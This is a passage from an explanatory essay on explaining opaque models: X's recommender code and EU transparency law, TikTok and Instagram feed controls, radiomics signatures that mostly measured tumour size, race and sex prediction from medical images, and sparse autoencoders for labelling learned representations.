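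X released the new code on 19 January 2026 under an open-source licence, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. In the documentation, which PPC Land quotes, X claims to have eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, replaces them. It takes a user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions, and predicts how likely the user is to react to each new post.

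X claimed to have removed only *most* heuristics, so its claim is consistent with keeping a rule that adjusts the ranking for author diversity after the transformer has scored the posts. *cross-LLM analysis* (2026), which compares three language models' readings of the code, dismisses the claim as marketing because of this rule, but the rule is a heuristic, not a feature. The claim about features is plausible, and helloai also describes the code as little more than one transformer with some connecting parts. The evidence for it still comes largely from X, and outsiders can't check whether X's servers run the published version.

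Removing hand-made features makes the code shorter but less informative. In the old code, a reader could look up a feature and see how the program calculated it. In the new system, the inputs are familiar actions such as likes, but the network turns them into a learned representation using parameters that it learned in training, which are not in the code.

A simplified version of the score shows what else is missing. For a user $u$ and a post $p$, it is

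$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,p)$$

where $a$ is a possible reaction, $P(a\mid u,p)$ is the chance that the user reacts in that way, and $w_a$ is the weight that X gives the reaction. Suppose that a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 2% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 25% and 0.5%. A like has a weight of 1. If a reply has a weight of 5, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.275, so B comes first. If a reply has a weight of 20, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.35, and the order is reversed. Even someone who knew the chances exactly could not tell which post came first without the weights, and *cross-LLM analysis* reports that X had published neither the weights nor its training data.

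The code shows which kinds of reaction the system predicts and the order in which it processes posts. The transformer also appears to score each post independently, so the other candidates would affect a post's place in the feed but not its score. None of this explains why one user saw a particular post on a particular evening. X could investigate that by deleting items from the user's history and rerunning the trained model, as researchers did with Likes. To do the same, an outsider would need the parameters, the weights and the user's full history.

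### "Main parameters" and the law

According to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language. These parameters must explain why the platform suggests certain information and include at least the most significant criteria. Platforms must also describe any options users have to change the parameters. The article does not require platforms to disclose code. The law firm Freshfields adds that platforms must make the relative importance of the parameters clear, but need not disclose every one.

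A platform might comply by writing, "We choose videos mainly by how long you watched similar ones, and to a lesser extent by your likes and comments." A user would learn more about the system from this than from "popular in your country." But every user gets the same text, so she can't learn from it which of her past viewing led to her current recommendations. The GDPR's right to an explanation applies to individual cases, but it covers only decisions with serious effects, and a video recommendation will rarely have such effects.

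The first fine under the DSA, €120 million for X, concerned misleading blue ticks, X's archive of adverts and researchers' access to data, not Article 27, as Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. In May 2026 Ireland's media regulator began an investigation of Instagram and Facebook that does involve Article 27, according to The Irish Times' *Instagram and Facebook are being investigated over content recommender systems* (2026). The regulator is examining whether users can easily find and choose a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and whether the platforms' design steers them away from it. Civil society groups had filed a complaint on the same subject in April 2025, as the research organisation ISD notes. Meta, which owns both platforms, denies any breach.

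In November 2026 the European Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok over its duties to assess and reduce risks. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*, the Commission concluded that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' stated wish to see less of something, and that the "not interested" button was not effective enough. It suggested, among other remedies, that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

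Offering a feed without personalisation seems to make little difference in practice. An Armenian news report, Mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it. The figure doesn't show whether the others prefer the personalised feed or have never found the setting.

### Testing the "Not Interested" button

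Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, had tested the same button. Using simulated phones, they had each account search for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watch 25 of the results. Each account then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed and watched only those on its topic. The researchers then "cloned" each account by copying its feed history onto several new accounts. Since the clones started out alike, any later difference between their feeds would come from what each clone did next.

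Over the next 200 videos, some clones skipped everything. Others watched the videos on their topic and then marked each one "Not Interested". The researchers ran the experiment five times for each topic. Both methods reduced the number of videos on the topic. Marking videos usually worked better than skipping them, even though the clones that did so had watched the videos first. But the "Not Interested" button is hard to find, because users have to open the Share menu or press and hold on the video.

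For a final 200 videos, some clones stopped objecting and watched videos on their topic again. In many cases the topic came to dominate their feeds once more, more often with cooking and fitness than with betting. This was at least partly because the accounts had gone back to watching, so the experiment shows that new viewing can override an earlier request. The Commission makes much the same complaint, though it considers the button less effective than the experiment suggests. One reason for the difference may be that the clones marked every relevant video, which few people would do.

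### A profile the user can edit

A platform could instead list a user's interests in plain language and let her correct the list. Instagram does this in a feature called Your Algorithm. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe the system behind it, which their employer, Meta, also uses on Facebook:

1. A language model reads a summary of the user's recent activity and proposes interests, such as "Reality TV".
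2. Software looks for events in her history that support each one and drops any interest with too little support.
3. The user sees a selection of the remaining interests. She might remove "Reality TV" and add "Painting".
4. The system stores her changes separately, so that later guesses cannot undo them.
5. For a new interest, it searches for matching videos, raises their scores and can reserve a few places for them near the top of the feed.
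6. It counts how many matching videos she has seen recently, to avoid flooding her with them.

In one review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of 7,261 displayed interests as accurate. The most common reason for rejecting an interest (41%) was that they had viewed such content without being interested in it. In those cases the listed interest was wrong even though it matched their behaviour, and users could see this at once because the interests were listed in words.

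The profiles are accurate partly because they leave interests out. Guo and colleagues compared them with a fuller reference profile written by a language model. Requiring at least three supporting events raised the share of a profile's interests that matched the reference from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of the reference's interests that the profile included from 46.2% to 28.7%. Guo and colleagues also say that the profile doesn't show everything the recommender has learned. The older ranking models still use their own learned representations, so a video may appear for reasons that aren't in the profile.

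An accurate list may therefore not be a faithful explanation of the feed. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendations in which the profiles that people found most representative of themselves produced only slightly better recommendations. A stricter test is whether the recommendations change appropriately when the user edits the profile, which *SteerEval* (2026) calls steerability.

Some systems fail this test. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) studied language models that predict a user's ratings from a written profile. The profile accounted for about 48% of the variation in predicted ratings, mostly by raising or lowering all of a user's ratings together. Only 4.1% of the variation depended on the combination of profile and item, or 16.1% when the model also had descriptions of the items. Two edits to the profile raised the average prediction by 0.195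 and 0.070, with no significant difference between genres. If every item's predicted rating rises by 0.195, their order stays the same, so the user gets the same recommendations.

Meta's system does better, probably because it uses the edits directly to search for videos and place them. On average, users received a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. Some of these videos would have appeared without the edit. To measure this, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of the system with more and more of its parts switched off:

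| Part removed | Fall in same-day delivery (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Higher scores for matching videos | 8.7 |
| Reserved places near the top | 11.1 |
| Search for matching videos | 13.7 |
| All of them | 33.5 |

Subtracting 33.5 from 79.6 suggests that roughly 46% of new interests would have received a match anyway, although the experiment used a slightly narrower definition of delivery. The figure for each part depends on the order in which the parts were removed, just as the order of changes mattered when reporters changed an average man's profile into Sara's.

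The evidence is weaker for removing an interest, which matters more to someone who wants to stop seeing a topic. In a separate experiment, a stronger filter reduced same-day reappearances of removed interests by 11.8% compared with the existing filter, so about 88% of them remained.

People liked 11.55% of the requested videos, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, but they skipped the requested videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. This suggests that a feed that follows stated interests could reduce a platform's viewing time, but it doesn't prove that asking for a topic makes people watch less, because the two sets of videos may differ in other respects.

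All of these figures come from Meta. Outsiders could check the effect of an edit by adapting Kaplan and colleagues' method to Instagram. They would give two accounts the same history, remove an interest from one and count how often the topic appeared in each feed.

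## Medical images: finding out what an unnamed measurement stands for

A user can tell at once whether "Reality TV" belongs on a list of her interests, but a doctor can't tell whether a patient's prognosis should depend on "grey level nonuniformity". Anyone can look up the formula for this engineered feature, but the formula doesn't show what the number stands for in the patient's body. To find out, researchers have altered scans and checked whether the predictions still held.

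### Hundreds of numbers from one tumour

*Radiomics* is the use of software to extract many measurements from medical scans. The term dates from 2010, according to the *Joint EANM/SNMMI guideline on radiomics in nuclear medicine*. In a typical study, a doctor or a program outlines the tumour on a CT scan, and software computes hundreds or thousands of numbers from the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) inside the outline. A learning algorithm then selects a few of these numbers and uses them to predict, for example, how long the patient will live. Researchers hope the numbers capture properties of the tumour that a radiologist can't see, as *Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* explains.

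Putz and Fietkau (2021), in *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*, sort the measurements into four families: intensity, shape, texture, and wavelet features, which software computes after filtering the image. A small example shows how two of them work. Suppose a tumour covers nine pixels with three shades of grey:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&2\\2&3&3\\3&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The intensity feature *energy* is the sum of the squared values. Each shade occurs three times, so the energy is 3 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 9 = 42.

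*Grey level nonuniformity* is a texture feature. In its usual definition it depends on runs, which are unbroken stretches of one shade. Reading along the rows gives seven runs: two of shade 1, three of shade 2 and two of shade 3. The software squares these counts, adds them up and divides by the number of runs:

$$\frac{2^2+3^2+2^2}{7}=2.43$$

Suppose another tumour has the same pattern twice, one copy below the other. Its energy is 84. It has 14 runs, with counts of 4, 6 and 4, so its nonuniformity is 4.86. Both numbers have doubled, although the texture is the same. Rearranging the original nine pixels so that no neighbours in a row match changes the texture, but the energy stays at 42 and the nonuniformity rises only to 3. A real tumour 5 cm across has 125 times the volume of one 1 cm across, so differences in size can easily outweigh differences in texture.

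Putz and Fietkau point out that energy also depends on a scanner setting, the thickness of the slices. If a hospital halves the thickness, the same tumour has twice as many voxels and about twice the energy.

### A signature that mostly measured size

In 2014 Aerts and colleagues published one of the best-known radiomics studies. As Putz and Fietkau describe it, the team started with 440 features and chose one from each of four families for its stability and its ability to predict survival. They chose energy, compactness (how closely the tumour resembles a sphere), grey level nonuniformity and a wavelet version of the same texture feature. The team fitted a model with these features, known as a *signature*, to the scans of 422 lung cancer patients.

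The usual measure for such a model is the *C-index*, the share of patient pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who dies first. Guessing scores 0.5. On data from other hospitals, one set of lung cancers and two of head-and-neck cancers, the signature scored between 0.65 and 0.69, and later studies confirmed it on three more datasets. *Computational Approaches in Theranostics* describes the signature as capturing variation within the tumour and patterns of gene expression. If so, patients with patchier tumours die sooner, and a computer can detect the patchiness on an ordinary scan.

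Welch, McIntosh and colleagues, including Aerts, tested that reading in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (2019). They refitted the model on the 422 lung scans and applied it to 527 head-and-neck patients. They also randomly shuffled the voxels in each scan but left the tumour outlines in place, which destroyed the texture and preserved the volume.

| Prediction from | C-index, head-and-neck patients |
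|---|---|
| The four features, original scans | 0.64 |
| The four features, shuffled scans | 0.64 |
| Tumour volume alone | 0.64 |

Three of the four features also had rank correlations with tumour volume of between 0.76 and 0.99. The correlation for grey level nonuniformity was 0.97 in the lung data and 0.99 in the head-and-neck data. When Welch and colleagues corrected the features for volume, the correlations fell and the features predicted survival less well. They concluded that the signature was a surrogate for tumour volume and that intensity and texture were irrelevant to its predictions.

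Putz and Fietkau accept most of this but think the conclusion goes slightly too far. In 2014, Aerts and colleagues found that adding their signature to volume raised the C-index from 0.63 to 0.65, from 0.68 to 0.69 and from 0.65 to 0.68, which were small but statistically significant gains. Welch and colleagues also used different software and a different set of head-and-neck patients. Some of the gain over volume alone may come from compactness, which correlated only weakly with volume and improved predictions when added to it. Size therefore explains most of the signature's performance, but probably not all of it.

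The way the team chose the features probably caused the problem. They kept features that gave similar values when patients had a second scan or another doctor redrew the tumour outline, and that also predicted survival. Tumour size meets both conditions, so the team ended up selecting features that indirectly measured size. Testing at other hospitals didn't reveal this because tumour size predicts survival there too.

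Later researchers have tried to remove the effect of size. *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature* (2021) built a signature for kidney cancer that depended on neither tumour size nor slice thickness, and it still separated patients into groups with different survival. Some radiomic features may therefore reflect more than size. But *Enhancing the stability of CT radiomics across different volume of interest sizes* describes how such corrections can discard many features or remove only part of the size effect. One kidney study discarded 473 of 1,160 features. A breast cancer study divided some features by volume and ran principal component analysis on others, but some of the results still correlated with volume. The principal component analysis also replaced features that were already hard to interpret with weighted sums of them, which are even harder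 to interpret.

### How to test a candidate meaning

The same approach works for any unnamed feature. Researchers list what it might stand for and then test each candidate in several ways:

- They can predict from the candidate alone. Tumour volume did as well as the signature.
- They can keep the candidate and destroy other information, as Welch and colleagues did by shuffling the voxels.
- They can hold the candidate fixed, for example by comparing only patients with tumours of the same size. If the feature no longer predicts survival among them, size was responsible.
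- They can destroy the candidate and keep everything else, for example by rescaling every tumour to the same volume before computing the features.

One test is rarely enough to show what an unnamed measurement stands for. Two unrelated predictors can both have a C-index of 0.64, so the equal scores alone would not have shown that the signature measured volume. The shuffled scans and the correlations made the case much stronger.

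The result also depends on whether researchers run the existing model on the altered images or train a new one. Suppose every X-ray from one hospital has a marker in both the left and right corners, and a model uses the left one to identify the hospital. If researchers blank out the left marker and run the same model, it fails. If they train a new model on the altered images, it learns to use the right marker and does as well as before. Running the old model shows what that model uses, while retraining shows whether the information is also available elsewhere, as it often is with correlated variables in credit files. The old model may also fail merely because its training images had no black rectangles in them.

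Tests can't rule out a candidate nobody thought of. Testing candidates separately also misses cases where several weak ones combine into a strong signal. Even a successful test identifies only what the feature stands for, not why large tumours are more dangerous or whether shrinking one would prolong the patient's life.

### Race in X-rays: every candidate falls short

A neural network that reads X-rays doesn't even provide a formula to start from. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one, and note that radiologists generally believe nobody can see it in an X-ray. They tested the networks on three large collections of chest X-rays. Given a random Black patient and a random patient who was not Black, the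 networks gave the Black patient the higher score for being Black at least 97% of the time in most tests. On X-rays from hospitals they had not trained on, the figure was 96% to 98%. The networks could also predict race from CT scans and, less accurately, from mammograms.

The researchers then tested one explanation after another:

| Candidate | Test | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Predict from it alone | 55% |
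| Breast density and age | Predict from them alone | 61% |
| Recorded diseases | Predict from them alone | 52–61% |
| Age, sex, disease and build | Predict from all of them together | 64–65% |
| Recorded diseases | Look only at X-rays with no finding | 91–95% |
| Bone density | Cap the brightest pixels and train a new network | 94–96% |

None of the candidate explanations comes close to accounting for the networks' performance. The breast figures are for comparison with the mammogram networks, which reached 81%. The networks also predicted race about equally well at every age, which is evidence against the idea that they detect the accumulated effects of worse living conditions.

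A network trained on data in which diseases were equally common in each group scored only 75%, which fits the pattern less well. Disease may matter more than the recorded diagnoses suggest, or balancing the groups may have left too few X-rays to train on. The test for bone density was also imperfect, since Gichoya and colleagues could not check whether traces of bone remained after they capped the bright pixels.

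They had no more success in finding where the information was. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports results for X-rays divided into nine squares. Networks trained with any one square blanked out still ranked 90% or 91% of pairs correctly. Networks trained on only one square scored 87% or 88% if it came from the top row, 81% or 82% if it came from the middle row, and between 60% and 75% if it came from the bottom row. The information is evidently in many places, so a network that loses one source can learn to use another.

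The team also filtered out everything except fine detail, until radiologists couldn't tell that the picture was an X-ray. Networks trained on such pictures still predicted race well. An already trained network did worse on X-rays with the apparently important regions masked. The remaining performance was above 86% in the earlier version of the study, but the published version gives only a lower bound of 67%. The masked regions may therefore matter more to that network than the retraining experiments suggest.

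Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any specific image feature that explained the result. That rules out the candidates they tested as complete explanations, but many small features together could still explain it.

### Partial answers since 2022

Later studies have found some of those small things. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) generated altered X-rays that changed a network's prediction and asked a panel of experts to name the differences. The experts identified a more conspicuous skeleton and differences in the volume of the upper lungs and the position of the collarbones. They considered whether the collarbone difference depended on X-rays passing through patients from the front or the back, but could not settle on a complete explanation.

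*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites research that found this viewing position to be a major contributor. It also cites Burns and colleagues, who showed that a model can identify race from an image's *histogram*, a count of how many pixels have each shade. A histogram contains no shapes, and shuffling the image's pixels would not change it.

In heart scans, the signal for race seems to lie largely outside the heart. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) found that networks given heart MRI scans focused on fat under the skin and on image artefacts, and confirmed this with experiments on scans with the heart removed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound, but their predictions of race were worse and did not carry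 over well to other hospitals. The race predictions seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups.

*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors, such as how staff take the images. It uses software to describe in words how two sets of X-rays differ. This is a good way to find features a network might use, but a difference between two sets doesn't prove that the network relied on it. The conclusion is also hard to apply to every case, because Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could still predict race when all the images came from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. These studies provide several plausible parts of an explanation, but not a complete one.

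A hospital may care more about whether a diagnostic network recognises race than about how a network can do so. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to find disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The resulting network ranked Black patients correctly 86% of the time, and they inferred that diagnostic networks are likely to use cues to race. The 2026 study of preprocessing casts doubt on that inference, because it found that diagnostic networks contained about as much information on race as a network trained on ordinary photographs instead of X-rays. A network's detailed representation of an image can include race without the diagnosis depending on it.

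A network might still misdiagnose Black patients more often without any radiologist noticing. Gichoya and colleagues recommend comparing error rates across groups, which can be done without explaining how the network recognises race. As with Amsterdam's welfare model, the comparison requires data on the people concerned that the model doesn't need.

### Sex in retinal photographs: differences that people can learn

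Eye doctors can't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but a network trained on about 1.8 million images ranks a man and a woman correctly 97% of the time. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to turn this ability into something a doctor could use:

1. They trained and tested a network on a much smaller collection, 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. It ranked 66% of pairs correctly on one test set and 73% on another.
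2. They looked at heat maps and synthetic images from the network and wrote down 14 measurable differences that these suggested, such as longer blood vessels in men.
3. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs. Nine differed significantly between men and women.
4. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs. Five held up.

The table shows the size of the five differences, in standard deviations:

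| In men's eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More nodes in the network of vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More of the upper outer quarter covered by vessels | 0.61 | 0.19 |

All five differences shrank in the larger set. The most striking differences in a small sample will include some that chance has exaggerated. Without the last step, the list would have included four differences that did not hold up.

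Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the differences, much as other researchers have tested whether chess players can learn a chess program's concepts. They showed 100 pairs of photographs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images, and asked them to choose the man's eye in each pair. The participants spent about 15 minutes on a presentation about the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, then took another test of 100 pairs. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9%, and the non-experts' from 52.0% to 66.2%.

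The test required participants to use what they had learned, not just rate it. But no group practised without hearing about the differences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of practice. The measured differences are also rather small for such a result. If the values follow bell curves, someone who always chose the eye with more nodes would be right about 58% of the time. Someone who measured all five differences exactly would be right about 65% of the time if the five were independent, and probably less often in reality, because four of them describe the same blood vessels. Participants may have picked up other cues from the practice pairs, or the test photographs may have shown the differences unusually clearly.

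The study also didn't test whether the network uses these differences. The researchers could have darkened the area around the optic disc in a woman's photograph and checked whether the network became more likely to classify it as a man's. The five differences are findings about eyes that the network helped suggest. Ipek Oruç, who led the study, said that it "opens the black box of AI" (VCHRI, *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*, 2024), but opening it would require showing that the network and the newly trained doctors rely on the same things.

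Researchers can also find differences without looking inside a network, once they know that they exist. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that combined known clinical measurements, such as colour, the shape of the optic disc and the position of an artery, and reached 77.9% in judging the sex of young adults. Delavari and colleagues object that the earlier work tested about 40 measurements on the same data without allowing for false positives.

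A follow-up study applied the approach to patients with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The researchers used 2,967 images and matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar control and disease severity, according to the Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention*. The matching was a way to keep these factors from explaining how the network told the sexes apart. The network predicted sex at least as well as earlier networks trained on small datasets of healthy eyes, and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* suggests that the disease may cause additional sex differences.

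The retinal study looks like a success and the X-ray study like a failure, partly because the two teams judged their results by different standards. In the X-ray study, age, sex, disease and build together ranked 65% of pairs correctly. Gichoya and colleagues wanted to account for the whole signal, so they rejected these factors as an explanation because the networks did much better. In the retinal study, people who had learned the new differences got 66% of pairs right. Delavari and colleagues counted this as a discovery because they wanted to find any part of the signal that a doctor could learn. Both judgements are reasonable given these aims, but the gap between 66% and the 97% reached by the network with the most training data remains unexplained.

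### Can proven accuracy replace an explanation?

Some researchers think medicine shouldn't demand explanations from a model that demonstrably works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects published arguments on both sides, including two cases in which a convincing explanation was a worse guide than measured results. Doctors once gave certain heart attack patients drugs to prevent irregular heartbeats, expecting to save lives, but the drugs increased deaths. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because theory predicted fewer recurrences, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Delavari and colleagues also cite a 2021 article that calls explainable AI a "false hope" for health care. Two of its three authors, Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner, also worked on the X-ray study, in which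 heat maps failed to identify any region that the networks consistently used.

The radiomics signature is the best argument for the other side. It had passed tests on six datasets besides the one used to build it, and it predicted survival, but it didn't measure what people thought it did. A doctor who took it for a measure of patchiness might add it to a prognosis that already included tumour size, and so count size twice. A company might choose patients for a drug trial on the same false assumption. A hospital that changed its slice thickness could shift every patient's score without knowing why.

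One can reply that these failures show a need for better validation, not for explanation. Welch and colleagues recommend testing whether a radiomic model predicts better than accepted clinical factors, and a rigorous comparison with tumour volume would have revealed most of the problem. Many studies fall well short of that. Putz and Fietkau cite a review of radiomics papers on lung cancer in which 13% had no validation and 36% tested their models only on data from the same source.

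Somebody has to think of volume before they can compare a model with it. Choosing that comparison means proposing what the feature might stand for, and the same is true of checking errors by race or by type of scanner. Good validation therefore includes some explaining, and it can miss any problem that nobody suspected.

The two historical examples also support holding prediction models to a more demanding test than most have passed, because the trials of drugs and surgery measured what happened to patients. A C-index measures only how well a model ranks patients. It doesn't show that doctors who see the ranking make better decisions, just as the retailer's fraud scores didn't reliably improve its analysts' accuracy. An equivalent trial would compare outcomes for patients whose doctors use the model with outcomes for patients whose doctors don't.

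A hospital would be justified in using a model that passed such a trial without an explanation, for similar patients and scanners, as long as it kept checking the model's errors. But a doctor who wants to choose a treatment based on what the number supposedly shows about the tumour needs to know what it stands for.

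## Learned representations: naming their parts or teaching them by example

Radiomics software computes "grey level nonuniformity" from a known formula, so any two hospitals that use the formula measure the same thing. A coordinate of a learned representation has no fixed definition. Two networks can make the same prediction for every input even though the same numbered coordinate measures something different in each.

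### Why a coordinate has no fixed meaning

Suppose that a network turns each news headline into two numbers, and its last layer combines them into a score that predicts clicks. The layer multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by −1, then adds the results. Now rotate the plane by about 53 degrees, which turns a point $(a, b)$ into $(0.6a-0.8b,\ 0.8a+0.6b)$, and rotate the weights by the same angle:

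| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Headline A | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Headline B | (1, 3) | (−1.8, 2.6) |
| Weights | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Score of A | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.56 + 0.44 = 1 |
| Score of B | 1 − 3 = −2 | −2.52 + 0.52 = −2 |

All the coordinates and weights have changed, but the scores are the same. This holds for any headline $h$ and weights $w$, because a rotation $R$ preserves weighted sums:

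$$(Rw)^\top(Rh)=w^\top R^\top R\,h=w^\top h$$

The attributions do change. If "absent" means zero, the second coordinate lowers headline A's score by 1 point in the original network and raises it by 0.44 points in the rotated one. Both attributions are correct, but they depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

The argument is weaker near layers that set negative numbers to zero, one coordinate at a time, as many do. In the rotated network, that would turn B's −1.8 into 0 and change its score from −2 to 0.52, so coordinates next to such a step are less arbitrary. But Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* that single neurons are often hard to interpret too.

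Rotating embeddings changes their coordinates but preserves patterns along a direction. If headlines about shocking events lie further along some line than other headlines, they still do after the rotation, along the rotated line. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) describes two assumptions behind the search for such lines. The first is that an embedding is a weighted sum of vectors, which researchers hope correspond to concepts. The second, the *superposition hypothesis*, is that a network can store more concepts than it has coordinates. For example, two coordinates can store three concepts if the concepts rarely occur together.

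### Finding directions

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a dictionary of such directions. Researchers usually call them "features", although the original model doesn't receive them as inputs. Movva and colleagues use the following version for an embedding $e$ of 1,536 numbers:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\bigr),\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

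The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every direction in the dictionary a strength. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per direction. It multiplies each column by its strength in $z$ and adds the results to get $\hat e$, an approximation of the original embedding. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss

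$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert e-\hat e\rVert_2^2$$

Other versions replace TopK with a penalty in the loss. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$, where $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero strengths and $\lambda$ is the amount each one adds to the loss.

Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with no offsets and $k=1$. If the encoder uses the same directions, the embedding (1.2, 1.6) gets the strengths 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. TopK keeps only the 2.0, and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), so a single nonzero strength recovers both coordinates exactly. Rotating the embedding and the dictionary together doesn't change the strengths.

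The loss doesn't require the directions to mean anything to people. Researchers hope they will, because any one text expresses only a small fraction of all human concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the method also can't reliably separate two concepts that always occur together. If every headline about floods also mentioned rain, in the same proportion, a single direction for both would reconstruct the embeddings just as well as two and take up only one of the $k$ places.

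### Labelling a direction and scoring the label

At this stage, a direction is just a column of 1,536 numbers. For image networks, researchers can generate a picture that makes a direction respond strongly, but for text they usually rely on examples. Movva and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o ten texts in which a direction was strong and ten in which it was weak, and asked it for a concept that appeared only in the first ten. They repeated this to get three candidate labels.

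To choose between the candidates, they had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each of 100 strong and 100 weak texts contained the concept. The score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of texts marked "yes" that were strong, and the recall $R$ is the share of strong texts marked "yes". Suppose the model says yes to 90 strong texts and 60 weak ones. Then $P$ is 0.6, $R$ is 0.9 and the score is 0.72. That sounds respectable, but a label that fits every text, such as "contains words", would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.67.

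*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more detailed test, in which a language model is given only the label and asked to predict where in a new text the direction will be active. Both tests measure how well the label matches the direction, not whether the original network uses the direction.

### Which headlines get more clicks?

Movva and colleagues applied the method to headlines from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers one of two headlines for the same article. The aim was to explain which headline in a pair got more clicks:

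1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with roughly a thousand directions on embeddings of the headlines.
2. A lasso, the kind of model that the Colorado county used for child-abuse referrals, picked the 20 directions that best predicted clicks.
3. GPT-4o labelled those directions.
4. GPT-4o-mini checked about 4,400 new pairs of headlines for each labelled concept, and a regression predicted clicks from its answers alone.

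In the last step, 15 of the 20 labels made a statistically significant difference. The table shows five of them. The separation is the difference in average outcome between headlines with and without the concept. The AUC is the share of cases that the label alone ranks correctly, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Label | Separation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions photography or images | 0.26 | 0.51 |
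| Mentions situations that evoke discomfort or embarrassment | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Refers to being surprised, shocked or unprepared | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Asks the reader a question | −0.12 | 0.53 |
| Mentions initiatives that benefit a community | −0.16 | 0.53 |

The label with the largest separation is nearly useless by itself for ranking headlines, probably because few headlines mention photographs. The same problem occurred with Facebook Likes, where the pages with the largest weights had few fans.

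Together, the 20 labels reached an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.62 to 0.66 for three other methods. Movva and colleagues also analysed restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Across the three datasets, 45 of their 60 labels were significant, while no other method had more than 24. The labels were also more specific than word counts. An earlier study of the speeches had linked the phrase "oil companies" to Democrats, which doesn't show whether the speakers supported or opposed them. Movva and colleagues' label was "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

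Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictive power a label can lose. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the separation of a label differs from that of its direction by at most

$$\delta=\frac{1-\min(P,R)}{\min(\Pr[\text{concept absent}],\ \Pr[\text{direction inactive}])}$$

Suppose a direction has a separation of 0.16, and it and the concept are each absent from 95% of texts. If precision and recall are both 0.9, $\delta$ is about 0.11, so the label's separation is at least 0.05. If both are 0.8, $\delta$ is 0.21, which is larger than the direction's separation, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the label separates the texts at all. Separations in the headline data are mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, so the test on new headlines is much better evidence than the theorem.

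The labels explain readers' clicks, not a model's decisions. A developer could use the same procedure on a model by replacing the clicks with the model's scores. The labels would then describe something that high-scoring texts have in common, but the model might be responding to something else they share.

### Making a model decide from the concepts

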